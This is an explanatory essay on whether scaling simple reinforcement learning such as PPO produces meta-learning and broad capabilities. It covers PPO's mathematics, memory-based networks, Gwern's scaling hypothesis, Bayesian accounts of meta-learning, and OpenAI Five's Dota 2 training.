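# Can scaling up simple reinforcement learning produce meta-learning and broad capabilities?

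## What is the claim, and what is needed to judge it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Between about 2018 and 2020, some researchers at OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, and several writers outside it came to believe, put simply, that nobody has to invent a cleverer learning algorithm. In their view, a simple existing one, run on a large neural network with enough computing power and enough varied experience, will produce a system that learns new tasks by itself and becomes capable in many fields.

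In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that OpenAI was betting that "simple DRL algorithms like PPO on top of large simple architectures" would "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities". DRL is deep reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning with neural networks, and PPO is one such algorithm. A system that meta-learns trains on many tasks and then picks up new ones quickly. Gwern was describing OpenAI's thinking as an outsider, and OpenAI did not publish this as its position.

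### Agent, environment, reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated robot or a piece of software. At each timestep the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to a choice of action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible action, and training changes the network's weights.

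The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and not merely at the next step. Researchers therefore score a moment in the game by its discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The discount makes the agent prefer earlier rewards and keeps the sum finite.

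In the MIT lecture *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Ilya Sutskever (2018), then OpenAI's research director, described the basic method of reinforcement learning as adding some randomness to your actions, comparing the result with what you expected, and, if it was better, changing the parameters to do that more often. He added that the method is robust and simple, but not very efficient.

### How PPO works

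Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one way of carrying out that recipe. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to fix a weakness in older "policy gradient" methods. Those methods collected a batch of experience, made one small update and discarded the batch. Making several updates on the same batch would have required less new experience, but in practice it often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed.

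PPO alternates between collecting data and updating.

1. **Collect.** A number of copies of the current policy run in parallel for a fixed number of timesteps. The program records each observation, the action, the probability that the policy gave to that action, and the reward.

2. **Estimate advantages.** A second learned function, the value function $V(s)$, predicts the return from a given situation $s$. For each step the program computes the surprise

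$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicted 0.5, the action brought no immediate reward, and the next situation has a predicted value of 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the surprise is $0.693 - 0.5 = 0.193$, so things went better than expected. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up the surprises from this step onward, and a further factor $\lambda$ shrinks the later ones:

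$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

3. **Update.** The program adjusts the weights to make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. It goes over the same batch several times. To limit how far the policy drifts, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

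$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. The program then discards the batch and collects fresh data with the new policy.

For example, if an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well, with an advantage of 2, and the update raises its probability to 0.13, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.3. The action would score 2.6 without the clip, but the clip caps the ratio at 1.2 and the score at 2.4, so raising the probability past 0.12 does not improve this action's score. If the advantage were −2 instead, the minimum in the formula would pick the full penalty of −2.6. PPO therefore ignores a large change only when it would raise the score. The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because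 the same weights serve every situation and updates for other actions can change this action's probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven small simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same procedure without the clip averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average reward over the whole of training, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 28 to PPO's 19 by performance at the end. So the argument for PPO in 2017 was that it was dependable and needed only a few changed lines in a standard program. These experiments were small (the robot policies had two layers of 64 units) and provide no evidence about scale.

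*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular methods of its kind, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still aims to improve on its clipped objective. PPO's main drawback is that it needs a great deal of experience, because it learns only from fresh data produced by its current policy. It therefore suits settings where experience is easy to generate, such as games, simulators and, later, text.

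### Two kinds of memory

A single observation rarely contains everything an agent needs. A robot hand cannot see how slippery a block is and must infer this from how the block just moved, which requires memory. The two network designs in Gwern's sentence provide this memory in different ways.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a set of numbers, its state, from each timestep to the next. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, and its central equation is

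$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The vector $c_t$ is the memory, $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current observation, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. At every step, the network also computes a "forget gate" $f_t$ and an "input gate" $i_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Where the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the old memory entry passes through unchanged, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Where the values are reversed, new content overwrites it. An LSTM thus compresses the whole past into a vector of fixed size.

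A Transformer stores an entry for each recent input, up to a maximum called the context window, and retrieves information from these entries with an operation called attention. The network computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for every stored position. It compares the query with each key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The network doesn't have to compress the inputs inside the window, but it loses whatever falls outside it. In the standard design, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the window's length. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

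In both designs the weights can stay frozen while the contents of memory change. This makes possible both slow learning, which changes the weights during training, and fast learning, which happens in memory afterwards. *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* describes an example in which a simulated robot arm's friction, gravity and other properties changed at random between training runs. A recurrent network with no direct information about those properties learned to infer them as it went, and it then performed better on a real robot.

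Researchers call both designs simple because each repeats a few generic operations and contains nothing specific to a task, such as the rules of a game or a grammar. Engineers enlarge either one mostly by adding units and layers. But "simple" describes only the algorithm and the network, not the simulator, the reward design, or the engineering that keeps thousands of machines working together. Gwern thought other laboratories could copy OpenAI's results fairly easily, but still warned against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce" involved. Judging whether simple methods produced a result therefore requires knowing how much these other parts contributed.

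### Measuring compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Gwern pointed out that this was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had mastered the board game Go three years earlier. Writers on the subject also count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten.

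### Four claims in one

Gwern's sentence bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | A simple algorithm such as PPO reaches expert level on hard tasks if it gets enough compute | Tasks where more compute stops helping, or where success depends on hand-built parts |
| Learning to learn | A network with memory, trained on varied tasks, picks up new tasks of the same kind with its weights frozen | Behaviour that does not improve with experience of the new task |
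| Breadth | The resulting learner also copes with tasks unlike those in its training | A sharp drop in performance outside the training range |
| Speed | Only money and compute are missing, so all this can come within a few years | A shortage of data, environments or ideas that money does not quickly cure |

A program that plays Go better than any human and does nothing else would support the mastery claim without settling the others. A robot policy that adapts to any friction it meets but is useless for folding a shirt would show learning to learn without breadth. A method might also produce a broad learner but require more resources than anyone can supply this century, in which case the speed claim would fail even though the others held. The learning-to-learn claim could also be true of networks that never receive a reward, and much of the evidence from 2020 comes from such networks.

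### Who made the case

Sutskever's talks come closest to a statement of the view from inside OpenAI, and they are more guarded than Gwern's summary of it. In the MIT lecture he called meta-learning "a beautiful idea that doesn't really work, but it kind of works". The method, he said, is to treat a whole training task the way ordinary machine learning treats a single training example. He added that it is limited because the test tasks have to come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and he compared this limit to leaving school for a job, where only a fraction of what one learned carries over. In the table's terms, he claimed learning to learn but conceded that breadth was still missing.

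Sutskever's hopes for breadth rested on self-play, in which an agent trains against current and past copies of itself. An opponent of equal skill always provides a challenge at the right level, so a simple environment can draw out complicated behaviour, and self-play "allows you to turn compute into data". OpenAI had seen this in a restricted one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, where its bot went from random play to beating the world champion in about five months. In what he called a speculative digression, Sutskever then argued that if a society of competing agents is a plausible place for general intelligence to emerge, and if the experience with the Dota bot carries over, the competence of such agents should rise very fast. This argument depends heavily on both conditions. He gave a modest example of self-play skills carrying over, in which a simulated sumo wrestler, alone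 in the ring, kept its balance when the simulator applied large random forces to it. He said the biggest open question of this research was how to get from whatever skills self-play happens to produce to tasks that people want done.

He also did not think compute was the only thing missing. Asked about language, he said that bigger and deeper models would go "surprisingly far" but that something fundamental was lacking. He gave the example of freezing a model after training.

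*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects early OpenAI emails, made public largely through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, that contain a bolder version of the claim. The writer of one email called self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's). The reasoning was that agents that can win only by outsmarting equals will keep getting smarter without limit. The founders were also thinking about money, and OpenAI has since written that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take far more resources than it had first imagined.

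Gwern's essay turned these hopes into a general theory. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern attributed a weak form to DeepMind, in which compute matters but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, much as evolution assembled the brain. The strong form closely resembles the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

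Gwern's main evidence, however, was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token of text, without any reward. The argument that prediction should lead to intelligence starts from a measure of error, the number of bits a model needs per character. Blind guessing takes 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs needs about 5, one that knows words needs 3 or 4, and at around 2 its sentences begin to make sense. Humans need about 0.7. On this argument, the remaining gap between a good model and a human consists of everything hard, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story, knowing that water in a freezer turns to ice, and following a chain of reasoning. A model can close the gap only by learning these things. Gwern admitted to having long found the argument suspiciously neat, because a low enough error would require understanding but nothing guaranteed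 that training would reach an error that low. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind.

GPT-3 shows what scale did for a network that learns by prediction. Extending this to reinforcement learning, as the sentence about PPO does, requires assuming that scale helps any simple learning rule on rich enough problems. Gwern cited OpenAI's Dota and robot-hand systems to support this assumption. But the essay also borrows AI researcher Yann LeCun's picture of reinforcement learning as the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of learning without rewards or labels, and Gwern expected large predictive models to become components that developers plug into other systems. This gives PPO a more modest role than the famous sentence does. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up.

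Andy Jones stated the speed claim most sharply in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). He defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't, because nobody realised it was possible. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment. Jones argued that they could easily afford a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger, and he expected such projects on "timelines measured in months".

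Jones went through the possible obstacles, including data, networking between chips, and the supply of chips. He found most of them surmountable, though not always within months. The most awkward was a forecast in OpenAI's own work that the scaling trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones suspected that he was misreading it. His forecast of timing did not come true. Nine months later he wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears, and that persuading the people who control budgets was much harder than he had thought. Gwern had similarly argued that OpenAI's rivals had the money and the hardware but lacked the conviction. If both are right, the claim that "only money and compute are missing" was incomplete, because conviction was missing too. Jones, like Gwern, was also extrapolating from a predictive model, so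 his post offers little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo instead assumed abundant compute. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked what developers could have built by 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects of GPT-3's class could use $10^{35}$ FLOP. Of his five answers, the closest to the claim about reinforcement learning is "OmegaStar", an enlarged version of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing agent AlphaStar with a network the size of a human brain. It would train on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, spending as long on each as AlphaStar had spent on StarCraft. Even this answer combines learning from reward with prediction, since the games use a tenth of the compute budget and much of the rest goes on predicting text, images and video. Another answer starts from a giant successor to GPT-3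 and adds an evolutionary search over systems assembled from it. The remaining three use simulated evolution, automated engineering design and brain simulation, and PPO has no special role in any of them.

Kokotajlo put the chance that this world would produce transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) within the five years at 90 percent. A timelines model by Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, implied about 50 percent. By Kokotajlo's estimate, raising that figure even to 80 percent would move the median forecast from roughly 2050 to 2040. But he relies on the breadth claim more than he argues for it. He wrote only that OmegaStar, with its 30,000 games, would "maybe" start to acquire skills that carry over from one game to another. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected more broadly that readers already know the scenario uses a trillion times more compute,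 and that the open question is what this would produce. Kokotajlo later accepted that the scaling trends might break before then, as they arguably had for LSTMs.

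## Why would reinforcement learning turn a network with memory into a learner?

Training on Kokotajlo's 30,000 games would be worthwhile only if it produced something that could learn the next game by itself. The argument that it should predates OpenAI's bet. Suppose that every trial brings a new task from a family of related tasks, and that the agent isn't told which task it has. Because the same weights have to serve all the trials, they can't store the answer to any one task, but they can store a procedure for finding it. If the network has memory and sees the results of its own actions, the policy that earns the most reward uses the early part of each trial to work out what the task is, and the rest to act on what it has learned. PPO only optimizes reward, but in this setting that pushes the weights towards a learning procedure.

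Researchers call the slow learning in the weights the outer loop and the fast learning in memory the inner loop.

### A bandit with two arms

The simplest case is a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine. The agent faces several arms, each paying out with its own hidden probability, and tries to get as many payouts as it can from a limited number of pulls, called a trial. For example, there might be two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, with a coin flip before each trial deciding which is which. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on this problem, among others, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

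Consider first a policy without memory, which pulls the left arm with some fixed probability $p$. In half the trials the left arm is the good one, and in the other half it is the bad one, so the average reward per pull is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.9p + 0.1(1-p)\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.1p + 0.9(1-p)\right] = 0.5$$

for every value of $p$. However much compute goes into training this policy, it will earn 0.5.

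A policy with memory does better. If $q$ is the chance that it pulls the good arm, its expected reward is $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$. On the first pull it has no information, so $q = 0.5$ and its expected reward is 0.5. Each pull then provides one clue. A win suggests that the arm just pulled is the good one, and a loss suggests that the other arm is. The clue is correct with probability 0.9. On the second pull the policy follows this clue, so $q = 0.9$ and its expected reward is 0.82.

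The third pull is no better. The two clues are both right with probability 0.81, both wrong with probability 0.01, and in conflict with probability 0.18, in which case the agent has to guess. So $q = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9$, and the expected reward is again 0.82. With three clues the agent can follow the majority, which is right with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$, so the fourth pull earns about 0.88 on average.

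| Pull | Clues so far | Chance of pulling the good arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.972 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.991 | 0.89 |

Over ten pulls, this policy collects about 8.4, compared with 5 for the policy without memory and 9 for a player who knew the good arm from the start.

The outer loop can find this behaviour because of how PPO assigns credit. An untrained policy pulls at random, so its value function comes to predict 0.5 for the next pull. After a win on the left arm, another left pull earns 0.82 on average, an advantage of +0.32, and a right pull earns 0.18, an advantage of −0.32. After a loss on the left arm, the signs swap. Making left pulls more likely regardless of past results therefore gains nothing, so the update can raise reward only by making the choice depend on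 memory. The simplest rule that does this is to stay after a win and switch after a loss, which earns an average of 0.82 on every pull after the first. To earn more, the network must remember more than the last pull.

### From prediction to reward

The method began with prediction problems. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, such as predicting $y$ from $x$ for a function that changed from one training sequence to the next. According to Wang and colleagues, the crucial detail was that at each step the network also received the correct answer to the previous step. Because all the functions belonged to one family, the network converged on accurate answers faster as training went on, and eventually it could make accurate predictions for a new function with its weights frozen.

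Two groups carried this over to reinforcement learning in November 2016. Instead of the previous correct answer, they gave the network its previous action and the resulting reward. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman, Sutskever and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley and OpenAI used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM. They trained it with TRPO, a forerunner of Schulman's later algorithm PPO.

In this design, a trial consists of several episodes of the same task. The network's memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. The outer loop maximizes the total reward of the whole trial, so exploring in one episode can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward in later ones. A survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the balance between exploring and exploiting as implicit in this objective, since nobody programs an exploration rule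 into the agent.

Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The Gittins index gives each arm a score and produces the best possible play in a standard version of the problem, although Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each arm's payout, based on the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. UCB1 favours arms that it has tried less often. The first two had the advantage of being given the true distribution of tasks. The table gives total reward, averaged over 1,000 new bandits.

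| Problem | Random | Gittins | Thompson | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

The learned procedure matched or slightly beat the designed ones on short problems and fell behind on the longest. The same happened in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where actions also affect what comes next. With 10 episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of the designed algorithms, but with 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

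The agent was also tested in mazes that it saw only as images. In a new small maze, it needed 52 steps on average to reach the target the first time and 39 the second, because it remembered some of the route. Sometimes, though, it forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with a different off-the-shelf algorithm, advantage actor-critic. On two-armed bandits with unrelated payout probabilities, the network beat Thompson sampling and UCB and trailed the Gittins index. Their figures average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they show what the method can do when tuned. An experiment with eleven arms and only five pulls is more informative about the mechanism. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm pays 5. A player who tries the ordinary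 arms one by one collects 11 on average over the five pulls. A player who starts with the eleventh arm averages only 0.55 on that pull but earns 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. The network learned to start with the eleventh arm, but Thompson sampling and UCB did not, because neither ever accepts a lower reward to gain information in this way.

The inner procedure can thus differ from the algorithm that trained it. In another experiment, payout probabilities drifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and the network adjusted how fast it discarded old evidence. In a third, the network behaved as if it were planning with a model of its environment, although the outer algorithm builds no such model. Wang and colleagues warned that this behavior has other possible explanations.

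For the bandits, Duan and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 updates on 250,000 steps each, or as many as 250 million pulls, to learn a procedure for playing a few hundred. The scaling argument depends on this trade, in which training uses a great deal of easily generated simulated experience so that the trained network needs very little afterwards.

### The Bayesian account

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to explain why the learned procedure comes so close to the best designed ones. Suppose 1,000 trials of the two-armed bandit all begin with a left pull. In 500 of them the left arm is good, and about 450 of those pulls win. In the other 500 the left arm is bad, and about 50 win. So of the roughly 500 trials that open with a win, the left arm is good in about 450, or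 90 percent, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives. Nobody has to compute this probability, because the way the tasks are sampled already produces good and bad left arms in that proportion among the trials the network trains on after a win.

In general, let $\theta$ stand for the hidden task and $x_{<t}$ for everything seen before step $t$. The predictor with the lowest average error over the whole family of tasks is

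$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The ideal prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible task, weighted by how plausible that task is given the history. The 0.82 above is such an average: $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$. In decision problems, the corresponding ideal is the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest expected reward over the family of tasks and so explores exactly as much as maximizing that reward requires.

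The account also predicts that the memory should contain a "sufficient statistic", a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the task. In our bandit, this can be a single number $d$, the number of clues for the left arm minus the number for the right. The odds that the left arm is good are then $9^d$ to 1. This compression matters because each pull has four possible outcomes, so a 100-pull trial has $4^{100}$ possible histories, far too many to store separately. Ortega and colleagues studied a similar case, a coin of unknown bias, where a predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails. They trained an LSTM with 20 units on such coins and plotted its memory. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

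This account also applies to predictors trained without reward, so it is relevant to GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its input.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for the exact optimum to be known, and trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and different training runs converged on the same behaviour.

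Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the memory states of one system could be translated into those of the other and still produce the right outputs. The optimal agent could stand in for the network very well, but the reverse translation was less accurate. They think the network keeps details it doesn't need. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the network may be in two different ones. The match in behaviour is better evidence than the match between memory states, which is weak on its own because even untrained networks often scored well on it.

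### Can it be prevented?

Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, later went further. He said that if a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes that memory, and the system trains on related tasks, then this kind of learning will emerge and nobody can stop it.

Taken literally, this is too strong, since it is easy to prevent by removing any of the conditions:

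- **Memory of outcomes.** When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, it performed at chance on every bandit, even the 0.9/0.1 one. It still had memory, and the outer loop still used the reward to train it, but the memory held nothing useful.
- **Tasks that vary but are related.** If the left arm were always the good one, the weights would simply store "pull left". If the tasks had nothing in common, experience with some would be no help on others.
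- **Reward that depends on finding out.** If a light showed which arm was good, the best policy would read the light and remember nothing. If each trial lasted a single pull, information would arrive too late to be worth anything.

Meta-learning can probably arise without anyone intending it. Ortega and colleagues showed that the conditions for it can occur by accident, even when all the data comes from one source. An agent with limited memory must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before. Each stretch of experience that follows looks to the agent like the start of a new task it cannot yet identify, so ordinary training on one long stream amounts to training on many tasks. They added that designers cannot easily control what an agent learns to learn this way, and considered this an open problem for AI safety.

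Botvinick's remark set off a debate on the forum LessWrong in 2020 about whether such a network contains a learning algorithm or merely recognises which familiar task it faces. The 0.9/0.1 bandit supports the second view, because there are only two possible tasks and the network finds out which one it has. The random worlds of Duan and colleagues are harder to describe this way, because each has 140 unknown quantities and no two are the same. Wang and colleagues also tested a network on pairs of photographs it had never seen, one of which brought a reward throughout the episode. From the second trial on, it always chose the right one, whichever it had picked first. It had learned which of two new pictures brought the reward, but the rule that one of them always would was already familiar.

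On the Bayesian account, recognition and learning differ only in degree, because a Bayesian learner always chooses among hypotheses it already allows for. With two hypotheses, we would call this recognition. Ortega and colleagues mention a family at the other extreme, which contains every pattern a computer program can generate and treats shorter programs as more likely. An agent that could recognise any member of that family would be a general learner by any ordinary standard. So it is more useful to ask how wide a trained network's family of hypotheses is than whether to call what it does recognition or learning.

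### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The optimality results assume that training reaches the best policy. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", and Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

It is easy to show that suitable weights exist. A large enough network can represent almost any procedure, including very capable ones, just as some sequence of keystrokes would produce a superb program. This gives no reason to expect that gradient updates from a reward signal will arrive there. The gap showed up in a measurable form in the work of Duan and colleagues. On the problem with 50 arms and 500 pulls, reinforcement learning brought their network to 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. They then trained the same architecture to imitate records of the Gittins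 strategy, and it reached the Gittins level on new bandits. The right weights were available all along, and TRPO had not found them. (DeepMind's later Algorithm Distillation relies on a similar kind of imitation.)

Wang and colleagues also found that success depended partly on luck. On the photograph task, with the best settings they found, 43 percent of runs of their larger network reached the maximum score, compared with 26 percent for a smaller network. The runs of each network differed only in their random starting point. Performance in the mazes of Duan and colleagues also varied greatly between starting points, and their reported results come from the best run.

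More compute could narrow this gap by allowing more samples, larger networks or more attempts, and the larger network was more reliable here. But in 2016 Duan and colleagues concluded from the imitation result that the outer-loop algorithm was the bottleneck, and they called for better algorithms. Two of them were soon associated with the view that a simple algorithm is enough.

### Outside the training family

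Even a perfectly trained network is optimal only on average over the tasks it trained on. Suppose the ideal player from the bandit example, which has learned that one arm is good and the other bad, gets a bandit where the left arm pays with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.9. It still counts every win on the left as evidence against the right. After a few wins on the left, it may never switch to the right arm, because on average it wins more often than it loses on the left. If it guesses whenever the evidence is tied, it ends up on the worse arm for good about 17 percent of the time. It also grows more confident in that choice, since in its family of tasks an arm that pays 60 percent of the time has to be the good one.

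*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a general weakness of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", with no special caution when they meet something they know nothing about. The paper changes the training procedure, and in simple decision experiments the resulting agents became sensitive to their own lack of knowledge.

In Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments, networks that had trained on arms with opposite payouts did worse when the arms were unrelated. But skill carried over well between bandits with opposite payouts. Networks trained on the easy version, or on a medium one with payouts of 0.75 and 0.25, did as well on a hard 0.6/0.4 version as networks trained on the hard one. Training only on the hard version carried over poorly to the easier ones. In the maze experiments, agents trained on small mazes still reached the target in about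 96 percent of much larger ones, but they improved on their first attempt in 71 percent of mazes instead of 92 percent.

These are modest extensions of the training tasks. The theory sets no limit on how far such extensions can go, but it also provides no method for widening them. Ortega and colleagues asked what property the training tasks must have if an agent is to have a certain capability, but they knew of no adequate formal language for answering the question.

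## What did OpenAI Five show about scaling simple reinforcement learning?

In 2018, Sutskever based his hopes for self-play partly on a bot that played one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI Five was an attempt to extend that success to the five-against-five game, using PPO, one large recurrent network and far more compute. It beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) described the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* and ran experiments on what made it work, so we can ask how much of the result came from scale.

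### The game and the system

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, compared with usually about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At each step it received about 16,000 values describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

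The length of the games was the main reason to expect a simple method to fail. A decision in the fifth minute may bring a benefit only in the fortieth. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed such problems needed fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among routines that each last many steps. The team still chose PPO because it made progress before the other methods they considered, which were evolutionary methods and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. This doesn't show that the alternatives would have failed at the same scale.

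The network had about 159 million parameters, 84 percent of them in a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units. Five copies of the network, with identical weights but separate memories, controlled the five heroes.

Between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran the training games. The current policy played against itself in 80 percent of the games and against an older version in the other 20 percent, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it no longer met. Each time the current policy beat an older version, the program picked that version less often. One pool of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the network to choose actions, and a second pool, with up to 1,536 GPUs, updated the weights. Each GPU in the second pool handled 120 samples of 16 timesteps, so the largest batch contained $1{,}536 \times 120 \times 16 = 2{,}949{,}120$ timesteps.

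By the championship match, training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days over ten months, about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. This figure covers only the GPUs that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30 percent of the cost. Most of the remaining cost came from playing the games. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota.

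### Results against people

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, Dota's annual world championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. But between the two events the team also more than tripled the number of parameters (which accounts for some of the extra compute), improved the inputs and gave the agent control of new actions and items. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from longer training.

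A few days after the match, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against the system to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it. Over four days it played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had begun. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. This is strong evidence that the system had mastered the game as OpenAI had restricted it. But four days is a short time to search for weaknesses, and OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-against-one bot.

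### Surgery and Rerun

Over ten months, the publisher of Dota 2 released updates to the game and the team made changes to the agent. Retraining from scratch after each change would have cost too much, so the team developed "surgery", a set of techniques for transferring a trained policy to a new network or game version without losing skill.

The simplest case is a new input, such as a timer for when certain creatures appear. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and the team lengthens $x$, it widens the weight matrix with zeros:

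$$\hat{W} = [\,W \;\; 0\,]$$

The output is unchanged, so the agent plays exactly as before. Later updates change the zero weights if the new input is useful. The team phased in new actions by gradually raising the share of training games that included them from none to all. It first gave the policy control of "buyback", which lets a dead hero pay to return at once, without phasing it in. The policy used buyback badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to a game in which both sides misused it. The team performed over twenty successful surgeries, and it switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

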